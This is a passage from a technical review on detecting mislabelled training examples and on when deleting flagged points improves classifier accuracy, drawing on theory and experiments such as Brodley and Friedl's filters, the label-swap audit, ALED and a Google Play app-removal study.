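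| Check and correct the flags, 40% precision | 9,400 | 600 | 7,744 |
| Oracle deletion | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

At 40% precision, deleting the flagged examples improves the data, but flipping their labels damages it. Checking the examples increases the effective size of the dataset by almost four times as much as deleting them.

Random deletion has a precision of h on average, which is below the threshold whenever h is below 1/2, so it never helps. But a detector can beat random deletion and still make the model worse. At 20% precision, deletion leaves an effective size of 6,084, compared with 5,760 for the random-deletion control and 6,400 for the full dataset. In this example, deletion at any precision between 10% and about 29.5% has a positive debugging value but makes the model worse. An experiment therefore has to report accuracy for the full dataset as well as for the control.

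The exact threshold is 29.5% instead of 30% because k is not tiny. If a is the share of the data deleted, the break-even precision is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-2h}{2\,(1+\sqrt{1-a})}$$

The threshold precision falls slowly as the deleted fraction a grows, but the highest precision any detector can reach falls faster, because the detector runs out of wrong labels to flag. With 10% noise, deleting 36% of the data with a perfect ranking gives a precision of 27.8%, which equals the threshold. Deleting more than that harms the model even if the ranking is perfect.

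A change in effective size produces a smaller change in accuracy. If the avoidable part of a model's error is 10% and is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective size, deleting flagged examples at 40% precision would reduce it to 9.7%, a gain small enough that variation between training runs could hide it. Oracle deletion would reduce it to 8.4%.

The break-even precision also depends on how one measures the worth of a noisy label. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which studies medical images labelled by AI models, measures it as the share of the information about the correct label that the noisy label carries. With two equally common classes and 10% noise, this share is 0.53, compared with 0.64 under the earlier measure. The break-even precision for a small deletion is then 27%, close to the 30% above, but with 1% noise it is 15% instead of 25.5%. The formula therefore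 makes the break-even precision for nearly clean data look much more certain than it is.

### Theories of imperfect filters

Recent theory on data selection comes largely from work on synthetic data, where one model generates the labels and a second model or a program filters them. The filter is a detector that deletes everything it flags.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, describe a filter by the share φ of right labels it keeps and the share ψ of wrong labels it keeps. They consider a linear classifier with unlimited data and prove that its accuracy is 100% if the noise rate is below

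$$\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and 0% if it is above. At that noise rate, exactly half of the labels that survive the filter are wrong. Below it, the right labels are in the majority and win with enough data, however many the filter discarded.

With unlimited data there is no trade-off, because discarding correct labels does no harm. In the example with 10% noise, the classifier would reach 100% accuracy without a filter. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to datasets whose size is comparable to the number of input features. Accuracy then changes smoothly with the noise rate instead of jumping from 100% to 0%. When training heavily penalises large parameters, the paper's formula for accuracy depends on the noise and the filter only through the effective size after deletion.

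One of their simulations uses a filter that keeps 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. With unlimited data, it could cope with a noise rate of up to 73%. Applied to 10,000 examples with 10% noise, it would flag 2,500 at a precision of 28% and slightly reduce the effective size, from 6,400 to 6,348. With 20% noise, its precision would be 47% and it would raise the effective size from 3,600 to about 4,800. The filter is equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones in both cases, so a filter that works well on one dataset can damage a cleaner one.

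Both theories assume that the filter's chance of keeping an example depends only on whether the label is right, or at least that the filter treats examples independently. A real filter has usually learned from data and may reproduce the errors in that data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression with verifiers whose knowledge may be biased, and finds that filtering can improve or degrade the model depending on the verifier's bias, its selectivity and the amount of synthetic data. A more capable model is also not always a better filter. When Feng and colleagues trained a model to summarise news on summaries generated by Llama-2, selection by the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2.

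Das and colleagues trained a neural network to classify CIFAR-10 images, using labels that a privacy method had randomly altered. They then deleted every example whose label differed from the network's own prediction and retrained. Their figures imply that this filter had a precision of 84–87% at all three noise levels they tested.

| Noise rate | Share of data deleted | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
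|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 24% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| 43% | 45% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| 67% | 69% | 57.8% | 63.8% |

The experiment had no random-deletion control, but deleting 69% of the data at random would be very unlikely to raise accuracy by six points. The experiment shows that very large deletions can improve accuracy when precision is high. It can't test the threshold, which lies well below these precisions.

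### What moves the threshold

The simple model treats all right labels as equally useful and all wrong labels as equally harmful. Suppose instead that each falsely flagged example adds v times as much signal as an average right label, and that each correctly flagged example removes u times as much as an average wrong one. For a small deletion, the break-even precision becomes

$$\frac{v - \tfrac{1}{2} + h}{u + v}$$

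With 10% noise and u = v = 1, the required precision is the familiar 30%. It rises to 53% if falsely flagged examples are worth twice the average. It falls to 20% if the flagged wrong labels do twice the average harm, and rises to 40% if they do half.

Detectors tend to flag examples that are hard to predict, and in fairly clean data these are probably more useful than average. Feldman and Zhang found that deleting the most memorised ImageNet images lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) offers a theoretical reason, based on linear classifiers trained on a selected fraction of the data. "Hard" examples here are those close to the boundary between the classes. If data are abundant, the labels are nearly perfect and the selector approximates the boundary well, the best selection keeps the hard examples and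 drops the easy ones. A detector that deletes hard examples does the reverse, so it needs higher precision to avoid lowering accuracy.

The best selection changes if the labeller draws the boundary in the wrong place. The wrong labels then lie between the labeller's boundary and the true one, and Dohmatob and colleagues prove that keeping the easy examples is best. Deleting hard examples does less harm in this case, and the threshold falls. They checked their predictions in simulations and on ImageNet. In their simulations of keeping hard examples, though, using all the data gave the lowest error in three of the four settings, all but the one with abundant data and correct labels.

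The harm a wrong label does also depends partly on where it falls. Diochnos presents a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an adversary who can alter both the input and the label of a random share of examples. Controlling just under 1% of the data is enough to prevent any method from guaranteeing an error rate below 1%. The adversary picks a kind of input that makes up 1% of cases and adds wrongly labelled copies until its right and wrong labels are equally common. Deleting a few of these copies would put the right labels back in the majority, so the break-even precision for such flags is very low.

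Isolated errors, such as the contradictory labels on placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP, seem to do little harm, but detectors find them more easily than consistent errors, which do more damage. The wrong labels a detector catches may therefore be less harmful than the average wrong label. If so, flags would have to be more precise for removal to improve the model.

Consistent errors also violate the assumption that labels go wrong independently. Independent errors partly cancel, so a larger dataset can make up for them. If most letters of a certain kind are mislabeled "memo", collecting more letters with the same mistake makes the model more confident in it. Flags that catch such errors are worth acting on at a lower precision than the formula gives.

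Noise can be uneven without causing this problem. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) notes that Laird's proof still works when the two classes have different noise rates, as long as both rates stay below a common limit. Diochnos also shows that when an adversary gets random opportunities to flip labels, letting it decline some of them does not increase the number of examples needed for learning. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't determine the break-even precision, but they suggest that moderate unevenness need not change it much.

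A larger number of classes raises the threshold if the noise is uniform. A wrong label then supports only one of the K − 1 rival classes, so it does less to help any particular rival overtake the correct class. Repeating the calculation with K equally common classes gives a break-even precision of

$$\frac{K-1}{2K} + \frac{h}{2}$$

for small deletions. With ten classes and 10% noise, this is 50%, compared with 30% for two classes. If most errors occur between pairs of similar classes, the two-class formula is a better guide. Either way, the formula is compatible with a CIFAR-10 run, covered later, in which flags at about 54% precision still raised accuracy.

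Neural networks may not follow this scaling. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) study training on a dataset in which some labels are random. For the first pass through the data, they prove an upper bound on the error that is inversely proportional to n(1 − 2h)², the same effective size as before, up to a logarithmic factor. On later passes the network trains on the same wrong labels again and can start to fit them. If the share of random labels is above a certain level, further training can increase test error. Each wrong label may therefore harm a network trained to fit every label more than it harms the averaging classifier, which would lower the break-even precision. Stopping training early avoids some of this harm, so deleting flagged examples helps less.

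Label noise barely affects some models. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a stylised high-dimensional case where the expected error on clean test data can approach zero even as the variance of the label noise grows without limit. Much of the noise ends up in directions that have little effect on predictions for new examples. Removing noisy labels would barely improve such a model, so deleting flagged examples may not be worthwhile even when the flags are quite precise.

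### Majority and consensus filters

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) reports both precision and accuracy, which allows a rough test of the simple model. Brodley and Friedl split the training data into four parts. For each part, they trained three classifiers on the other three parts: a decision tree, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Each classifier then marked a label in the remaining part as wrong if it predicted a different one. Two filters use these marks, and neither is an attribution method. The majority filter deletes an example if at least two of the three classifiers mark it, while the consensus filter deletes it only if all three do.

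Brodley and Friedl distinguish between discarding a correct label and keeping a wrong one. Suppose three classifiers each misjudge 20% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, independently of one another. The majority filter then discards 10.4% of correct labels and keeps 10.4% of wrong ones. The consensus filter discards only 0.8% of correct labels, because all three classifiers must be mistaken at once, but it keeps 48.8% of wrong ones, because one mistaken vote is enough to keep a label.

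Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so the filters work less well in practice, but the pattern is similar. On satellite data with 11 types of land cover, at a nominal noise level of 20%, the majority filter discarded 20% of the correct labels and kept 18% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter discarded 7% of the correct labels and kept 42% of the wrong ones.

Brodley and Friedl added noise only between classes that experts considered easy to confuse, so a nominal level of 30% corrupted between 20% and 37% of the training labels on the four datasets below. They left the test labels unchanged and averaged ten runs. The table shows test accuracy at the 30% level for the classifier that did best on each dataset without added noise.

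| Dataset and classifier | No added noise, no filter | 30% noise, no filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, nearest neighbour | 87.3% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Road scenes, decision tree | 80.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Outdoor scenes, nearest neighbour | 96.2% | 80.3% | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Credit approval, linear | 83.5% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 77.9% |

The gains on credit approval at this level could be due to chance, but the others are large. At a nominal 20% noise, the majority filter raised the linear classifier's accuracy on the credit data from 78.4% back to its original 83.5%. But with no added noise, it reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy on outdoor scenes from 96.2% to 94.6%, because few labels were wrong and the filter mostly discarded correct ones.

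The majority filter did better on average, although its flags were less precise. Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping mislabeled examples hurt accuracy more than discarding correctly labeled ones. They recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful, because losing some correctly labeled examples matters less then, and the consensus filter when data are scarce.

The simple model does not support this advice. Its break-even precision depends on the noise rate and the share of data deleted, but not on the size of the dataset. For the land-cover data at 20% noise, the effective size calculated from the counts of discarded labels is about 1,570 without a filter, 1,865 with the majority filter and 1,940 with the consensus filter. The model correctly predicts that both filters help, but it wrongly ranks the consensus filter higher. All three classifiers were more accurate with the majority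 filter.

The nearest-neighbour classifier shows how this can happen. It copies the label of a single example, so other examples can't correct a wrong label, and adding data at the same noise rate doesn't make copying a wrong label less likely. Deleting a correctly labelled example often does no harm, because the next-nearest example has the same label, and this becomes more likely as the dataset grows. Brodley and Friedl's advice makes sense for such a classifier, but less sense for one that averages over many examples.

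The difference also shows up at low precision. At a nominal noise level of 5%, the majority filter discarded 569 land-cover examples. Brodley and Friedl had corrupted the labels of only about 101 of these, a precision of 18%. That is below the model's threshold of about 26% for this case, yet nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.3%. Decision-tree accuracy barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.3%, but it reached 85.8% with the consensus filter, whose precision was 35%. The same flags can therefore be precise enough to help one classifier but not another. The majority filter's true precision may have been higher than 18%, because some of the original labels were probably wrong too.

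The fifth dataset shows that an increase in accuracy can be misleading. It describes days in an Australian bushfire region, rated from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe). Before Brodley and Friedl added any noise, the majority filter removed all but about 49 of the 972 training days with a fire. The decision tree's test accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, because about 70% of days have no fire and a classifier trained on the filtered data predicts "no fire" almost every time. At a nominal noise level of 5%, only about 3% of the flagged labels were ones Brodley and Friedl had corrupted, but accuracy still rose by 11 points. They suspect that the weather measurements can't distinguish degrees of severity, or that the original ratings were too subjective for any filter to work.

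## When deleting flagged points lowered held-out error

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that automatic deletion can help. They retrained image classifiers without flagged examples in 22 noisy settings, and test accuracy rose in all 22, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. Several other experiments from 2023 to 2026 also found gains, but without reporting a random-deletion control.

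### How the label-swap audit works

Li and colleagues call their detector the label-swap audit. It needs only a trained model and the training examples with their recorded labels. The first step is to calculate each example's gradient for part of the network (about 2.95 million parameters in one of the two networks tested). The audit then discards the signs and the overall size of the gradient, which leaves the gradient allocation:

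$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Here g_i(y) is the gradient of the loss on example i when its label is y, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A gradient of (3, −1, 6) has the allocation (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and dividing that gradient by 1,000 leaves the allocation unchanged. The allocation therefore shows what share of the gradient is in each part of the network, but not how large the gradient is.

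Next, the audit averages the allocations of all examples with the same recorded label, which gives a mean μ_c for each class c. The margin measures how well an example fits a label:

$$\text{margin}_i(y) = s_i(y, y) - \max_{c \neq y} s_i(y, c)$$

Here s_i(y, c) is the cosine between q_i(y) and μ_c, which is 1 when the two have the same pattern. A positive margin means that the example resembles the class y more than any other class. (When y is the recorded label, the calculation leaves the example out of its own class mean.)

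Finally, the audit finds the other class that the example most resembles, recalculates the gradient as if that were the label, and flags the example if the new margin is larger than the old one. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Its allocation might have a cosine of 0.80 with the dog mean and 0.85 with the cat mean, which gives a margin of −0.05. If relabelling it "cat" gives cosines of 0.92 with the cat mean and 0.80 with the mean of the next closest class, the margin rises to 0.12 and the audit flags the photograph.

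Comparing two labels for the same example matters most when label noise is high and wrong labels distort the class means. With 58% of labels wrong, only 4% of examples had a negative margin early in training, but the label-swap rule flagged 59% of them.

### Why loss and self-influence lose their signal

The error that drives a classifier's training is the difference between its predicted probabilities and the recorded label. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 60%, the error for that class is 0.4, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. The gradient shrinks along with this error, and self-influence from a single checkpoint shrinks with its square. Once a network has fitted its wrong labels, correct and wrong labels both have tiny losses and gradients, so the size of either is much less useful for identifying the wrong ones.

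On the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from paid annotators, the loss had a detection AUC of 0.98 after two passes through the data. After 40 passes, the AUCs for the loss and self-influence were both down to the 0.73–0.76 mentioned earlier.

The allocation keeps more of the signal because a layer's gradient is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and the error passed back from the output. The inputs carry the content of the photograph, and the pattern of the error depends on the label. Fitting the label "dog" to a cat shrinks the error, but the layer's inputs still look mostly like those of a cat. Dividing by the gradient's total size removes the shrinkage and leaves the mismatch between the inputs and the label. When Li and colleagues skipped this division, the audit's AUC on the same labels fell from 0.965 to 0.784.

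Detection also depends on which layers the rule uses. Across eleven training sets, the same rule applied to only the final features and output probabilities had an average AUC of 0.957 after two passes through the data but 0.654 at the end of training. When applied to the last four blocks of the network, it averaged 0.958 at the end of training. Fitting wrong labels seems to change the last features most, so detectors that use only those features may degrade more with long training.

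Someone who trains the model themselves may not need the label-swap audit. In seven of eight settings, plain loss after two passes separated wrong labels from right ones better than the audit did after 40. The audit is most useful when only the final model is available.

### Retraining without the flagged examples

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on eleven noisy training sets, running each combination five times. After training, they audited the full training set, deleted the flagged examples and trained again with the same settings and random seed. For ViT-S, they also tried deleting the same number of examples with the highest final loss, and deleting everything confident learning flagged.

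The table shows test accuracy for ViT-S. The three CIFAR-10N sets label each image with the majority vote of three annotators ("aggregate"), one annotator's label ("random"), or a wrong label if any of the three gave one ("worst"). CIFAR-10H also uses one annotator's label for each image. Food-101N contains web photographs of dishes, labelled by search query.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | No deletion | Random deletion | Highest loss | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
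|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.1% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 9.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10N random | 17.2% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Food-101N | 18.4% | 80.3% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 20% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 20% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
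| Food-101, uniform noise | 40% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 40.2% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 60% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 60% | 54.1% | 54.8% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Mean | | 77.3% | 77.5% | 85.8% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

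Random deletion hardly changed accuracy, even when it removed more than half of the data. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, deleting 57% of the examples at random changed accuracy from 54.1% to 54.8%. Losing correctly labeled examples therefore did little harm, probably because the pretrained networks already had useful features and needed few examples to adapt them. Mistaken flags may do more harm when a network is trained from scratch.

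The flags were also very precise. On the CIFAR and Food-101 sets, 90–99.7% of the deleted examples had wrong labels, as did 73–77% on Food-101N. These figures are so far above any plausible break-even precision that the experiment can't be used to locate it.

On clean labels, the audit flagged at most 1.2% of the training set. Deleting those examples had little effect on accuracy (at most 0.13 points), mainly because there were so few of them.

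Deleting by loss gives a better idea of what happens with weaker flags. Its average precision was 75.3%, compared with 93.7% for the audit, but it still raised mean accuracy by 8.5 points. The loss used here was measured after the network had fitted its wrong labels, which is when loss is worst at identifying them. Li and colleagues did not test deletion based on the loss after two passes.

Confident learning and the audit are level on average, but confident learning gave higher accuracy on all six sets with labels from people or the web, while the audit did better on four of the five with uniform noise. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning deleted 33.6% of the examples at 84.2% precision, and the audit deleted 20.6% at 95.5%. That works out to a recall of about 70% for confident learning and 49% for the audit. The benefit of removing more wrong labels apparently outweighed the harm of discarding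 more correct ones, as it did for Brodley and Friedl's majority filter. However, confident learning needs four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while auditing all 50,000 images took under three minutes.

Li and colleagues' accuracy after training on clean labels gives a rough ceiling for the gain from oracle deletion, which they did not report. This ceiling is probably slightly too high, because the clean training set keeps every example. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, deleting the examples the audit flagged recovered 89–96% of the accuracy that ViT-S had lost to wrong labels, but with human labels on CIFAR images it recovered only 27–65%.

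Human errors are harder to recover from because many confuse similar classes. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the correct one, such as another kind of tree. The final ViT-S audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the other wrong labels. In CIFAR-10H, most of the wrong labels are on images that other annotators also found hard.

### Limits of this experiment

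Li and colleagues compared the retrained models with networks they had deliberately trained well past their best test accuracy, to study models that had memorised label errors. Stopping the original training earlier would probably have raised accuracy without deleting any data. After two passes over the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, ViT-S disagreed with 39.5% of them, almost exactly the share that was wrong. Early stopping alone might therefore have produced some of the 17-point gain on that set.

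The retraining comparison also excluded all attribution methods, including TracIn. With five checkpoints, TracIn had an average detection AUC of 0.935 across the 22 settings, compared with 0.949 for the audit, so deleting the points it flagged might have worked nearly as well.

The evidence covers only images. Li and colleagues also tested detection with three language models on text classification, where the average AUC was 0.723. On a set of news articles with 37.4% of the labels wrong, the audit flagged at most 1% of the examples when it used a RoBERTa model that had fitted its labels. Deleting so few could hardly have changed accuracy, and the paper reports no retraining on cleaned text.

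### The retraining method changes the gain

In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of retraining after deletion. Their detector fits a logistic regression to features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. It then applies confident learning to the predictions, averaged over altered copies of each image.

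In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 10–60% of training images were given the wrong label that a trained model scored highest. After the flagged images were deleted, either the whole network was retrained (fine-tuning) or only a linear classifier on top of its fixed features (linear probing). Deletion raised accuracy at almost every noise rate. The gains were largest at 30–40% noise and smaller at lower rates, where the wrong labels had done less damage. At 50–60% noise, accuracy dropped sharply under every method, although deletion usually still helped.

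Without deletion, fine-tuning lost more than ten points at intermediate and high noise rates, while linear probing lost less. A linear classifier on fixed features can't easily memorise individual mistakes, so removing them helps it less. Fine-tuning gave the better final model at low noise, and linear probing did at high noise. Deleting flagged points and retraining less of the network could each provide part of the same benefit.

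Srikanth and colleagues used early stopping with clean validation labels, so overtraining doesn't account for all the damage from wrong labels. But they also used the validation set to measure the retrained models' accuracy, which may make the results slightly too favourable. They report no random-deletion control. In most of the synthetic tests, TracIn found wrong labels about as well as their own detector, though with a cut-off taken from confident learning. They did not retrain without the points TracIn flagged.

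They also cleaned two datasets with natural errors. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays, with training labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. METER-ML contains 86,599 sets of aerial and satellite images of places such as landfills, with training labels from public records that can be out of date. Experts labelled the validation and test sets of both.

An X-ray can show several conditions, so you can delete the whole image or just the suspect label. Deleting whole images worked poorly, perhaps because it also threw away correct labels. The best strategy was to try several options for each class and keep whichever did best on the validation set. With 5% of CheXpert, this raised the AUC for an enlarged heart by 3.3 points (out of 100) and for a partly collapsed lung by 3.0, but lowered it for fluid in the lungs by 0.5. With 5% of METER-ML, the AUC for landfills rose by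 6.1 points.

The improvements were largest with roughly 4,000 to 20,000 training examples and mostly disappeared with more. This fits the simple model of effective size, in which a cleaner dataset helps less once the avoidable error is small. The validation search also gave the cleaned models access to expert labels that the uncleaned baseline did not use. A random-deletion control with the same search would show how much of the improvement came from the search.

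### ALED's one-third cut in test error

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALED, a label-error detector for datasets with two classes. ALED takes the features from just before a network's output layer and reduces them to a few dimensions, one of which runs between the averages of the two classes. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, using a method that resists outliers, and repeats this with different random dimensions. ALED flags an example if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its own. ALED compares features, so it is not an attribution method.

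Chaudhry and colleagues tested deletion on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They gave 10% of the training and validation images wrong labels, fine-tuned a pretrained network, deleted the flagged images and retrained. Over 50 trials, deleting the images that ALED flagged lowered error on a clean test set by 33.8%. Deleting those that confident learning flagged lowered it by 6.2%, or by 13.5% for a version that compares features.

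The 33.8% reduction is relative, so it would be about five percentage points if the original error were 15%, but less than two if the original error were 5%.

ALED also had higher recall. In a separate detection test on the same X-rays with 5% noise, it found 80% of the wrong labels at 79% precision, while confident learning found 17% at 91% precision. If the same difference held at 10% noise, confident learning would have left most of the wrong labels in the data. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that missing a wrong label often does more harm than deleting a correct example, especially in large datasets with many similar examples.

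The experiment removed flagged images from both the training and validation sets, and each removal probably improved the model. Training keeps the version of the network that does best on the validation set, so a cleaner validation set could lead to a better choice even if the training data stayed the same. The experiment does not separate the two effects, and it reports no control in which random images were deleted instead.

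### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, tested deletion with their own detector and several attribution methods. They start from the influence formula, where the held-out gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example and only the example's own gradient varies. They reason that if harmful points are a small minority, their gradients should be unusual, and an ordinary outlier detector could find them without the heavy computation that the Hessian requires. But rare examples with correct labels can also have unusual gradients.

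One version of the method uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after few splits. Two simpler versions use the length of the gradient, measured as the sum of its absolute entries (L1) or as its Euclidean length (L2). Ranking by L2 length gives the same order as single-checkpoint TracIn self-influence if both use the same layers.

Chhabra and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on human-labelled CIFAR images, deleted the flagged images, and retrained the model. For their own method, outlier gradient analysis, they used a deletion budget of 5% of the training set. The ranges below cover the three versions of that method, five attribution methods, and three scores based on the model's predicted probabilities.

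| Training labels | No deletion | Attribution methods | Probability scores | Gradient outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 90.87% | 91.41–92.07% | 91.11–91.38% | 91.36–92.21% |
| CIFAR-10N random | 89.17% | 89.58–90.05% | 90.05–90.09% | 90.20–90.66% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 82.27% | 83.01–83.40% | 83.57–83.65% | 82.99–84.20% |
| CIFAR-100N | 57.36% | 59.48–60.73% | 60.51–60.94% | 60.32–61.40% |

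Every method improved accuracy on every set, so this is the most direct evidence in favour of attribution methods among these experiments. But the main comparison has no random-deletion control, which would help in interpreting the CIFAR-100N results. About 40% of the CIFAR-100N labels are wrong, so deleting 5% of the examples, even with perfect precision, would lower the noise rate only to 37%. Accuracy still rose by up to four points. Li and colleagues gained 4.5 points with ConvNeXt-T on the same labels, but they deleted 14% of the data. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but something other than removing wrong labels may have contributed to the ResNet's gain.

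In a small artificial test, better detection did not always give a better model. The training set had 250 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The L1 and L2 versions classified 98% of the points correctly as mislabelled or not, but deleting the points they flagged lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. The isolation forest classified 96% correctly, and deletion raised test accuracy to 96%. Flagging nothing would have classified 92% correctly. The test set had only 100 points, so the differences in test accuracy come from a few points.

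### What the successful experiments share

High noise is the most obvious common factor. Li and colleagues measured gains of 0.3–1.7 points when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong and 28–47 points when 60% were. But the gain doesn't depend only on the noise rate. At close to 20% noise, deleting flagged points raised ViT-S accuracy by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and by only 1.9 points on Food-101N.

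In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of deletion depended more on how much accuracy could still be gained than on the detector's precision. They tested uniform noise at rates of 5–40%. Their detector combines disagreement with neighbours, distance from cluster centres and, in one version, the model's average error during training. On MNIST with 40% noise, it found over 99% of the wrong labels at over 99% precision, but deletion barely changed accuracy because the network trained on noisy labels was already close to its maximum. The largest improvement came on ImageNet-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, at 40% noise. Accuracy fell in some low-noise settings. They compared their method with confident learning but reported no random-deletion control.

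A network that has memorised wrong labels has more accuracy to gain from their removal. But memorisation also makes those labels harder to detect from the final loss, because the network fits them closely and their loss is low. Using an early checkpoint, or predictions from models trained on other parts of the data, can avoid this problem.

The experiments also used test labels from a better source than the training labels, such as a panel of experts or the original labels before noise was added. With two classes and 10% of test labels wrong at random, a true accuracy gain of five points would be measured as four.

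Most of the large gains come from benchmarks where the experimenters added the errors or already knew how common they were. CheXpert and METER-ML are closer to what someone cleaning a new dataset would face, because nobody knew their noise rates in advance. On these two datasets, deleting flagged points improved results for some classes by a few points when training data were scarce, but made little difference when the full datasets were used.

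## When deleting flagged points changed nothing or did harm

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues deleted 16 different sets of flagged apps from the Google Play training data, and every deletion lowered the model's score. The Google Play data contain more than twice as many examples as CheXpert and METER-ML combined. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four cleaning methods on 17 other datasets, and three of the methods did not differ significantly from doing nothing. The detectors in both studies rely on neighbours, unusual features or a model's predictions rather than attribution, so the results are mainly evidence about deletion in general.

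### Three detectors and 870,514 apps

The Google Play model predicts whether an app will disappear from the store, using 47 pieces of metadata such as its permissions, downloads and time since its last update. It combines 11 classifiers built with XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the ones before it. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random removed app above a random stable one.

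The first detector is an isolation forest, which Dobles Montalvan and colleagues fitted separately to the removed and the stable apps. It flags the 5% of each group that are easiest to isolate. The second, the neighbour vote described earlier, flags 27% of all apps. The third, prediction inconsistency, fits a logistic regression to four-fifths of the data and flags the apps in the remaining fifth that it misclassifies. Repeating this for each fifth flags 30% of all apps. XGBoost would have been a poor choice for this detector, because it would have deleted the apps that are hard for the final model to classify.

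| Apps deleted from the training set | Number deleted | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 | |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 | −0.0009 |
| Flagged by the isolation forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | −0.0026 |
| Flagged by the neighbour vote | 162,690 | 0.7852 | −0.0056 |
| Flagged by prediction inconsistency | 185,451 | 0.7681 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 | −0.0218 |

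The smallest loss could be due to chance. The study includes no significance tests, but an AUC of 0.79 on 261,155 test apps has a standard error of roughly 0.0009, and the loss from prediction inconsistency is about 25 times as large.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues observe that the loss grows with the number of apps deleted. But which apps are deleted also matters a great deal. In a version of the experiment with a single XGBoost model, they varied the number of neighbours that vote. Going from five neighbours to 50 raised the number of deletions only slightly, from 162,690 to 169,062, but nearly tripled the loss, from 0.0048 to 0.0131.

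The main experiment has no random-deletion control, but another version comes close to one. It trains each classifier on a balanced subset of 100,000 apps, so deletion changes which apps are available but not how many are used for training. Deleting the apps flagged by prediction inconsistency lowered the AUC from 0.7941 to 0.7689, which is below the 0.7742 from subsets of only 2,000 apps without any deletion.

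The detector's design probably explains this. After deletion, every remaining label matches the prediction of a logistic regression. XGBoost can learn patterns that a linear model can't represent, such as a permission that is suspicious in a wallpaper app but normal in a messaging app. It would learn such patterns from the apps that the linear model gets wrong, but the detector has deleted them.

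The same deletion slightly raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here for predicting "removed"), from 0.7326 to 0.7375. But the precision and recall figures imply that the model now predicted "removed" for about 58% of the test apps instead of 52%. Since 56% of the apps were removed, a model that predicted "removed" for every app would have an F1 of 0.72. The AUC is a better guide here because it depends only on how the model ranks the apps.

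### What the flags say about the labels

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained models on the flagged apps alone. The model trained on the 3,021 apps that all three detectors flagged in one part of the training data had a test AUC of 0.2518, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. In this set, features and labels are related in the opposite way to the rest of the data. Training on the apps flagged by prediction inconsistency gave an AUC of 0.2431, and training on those flagged by the isolation forest gave 0.6039.

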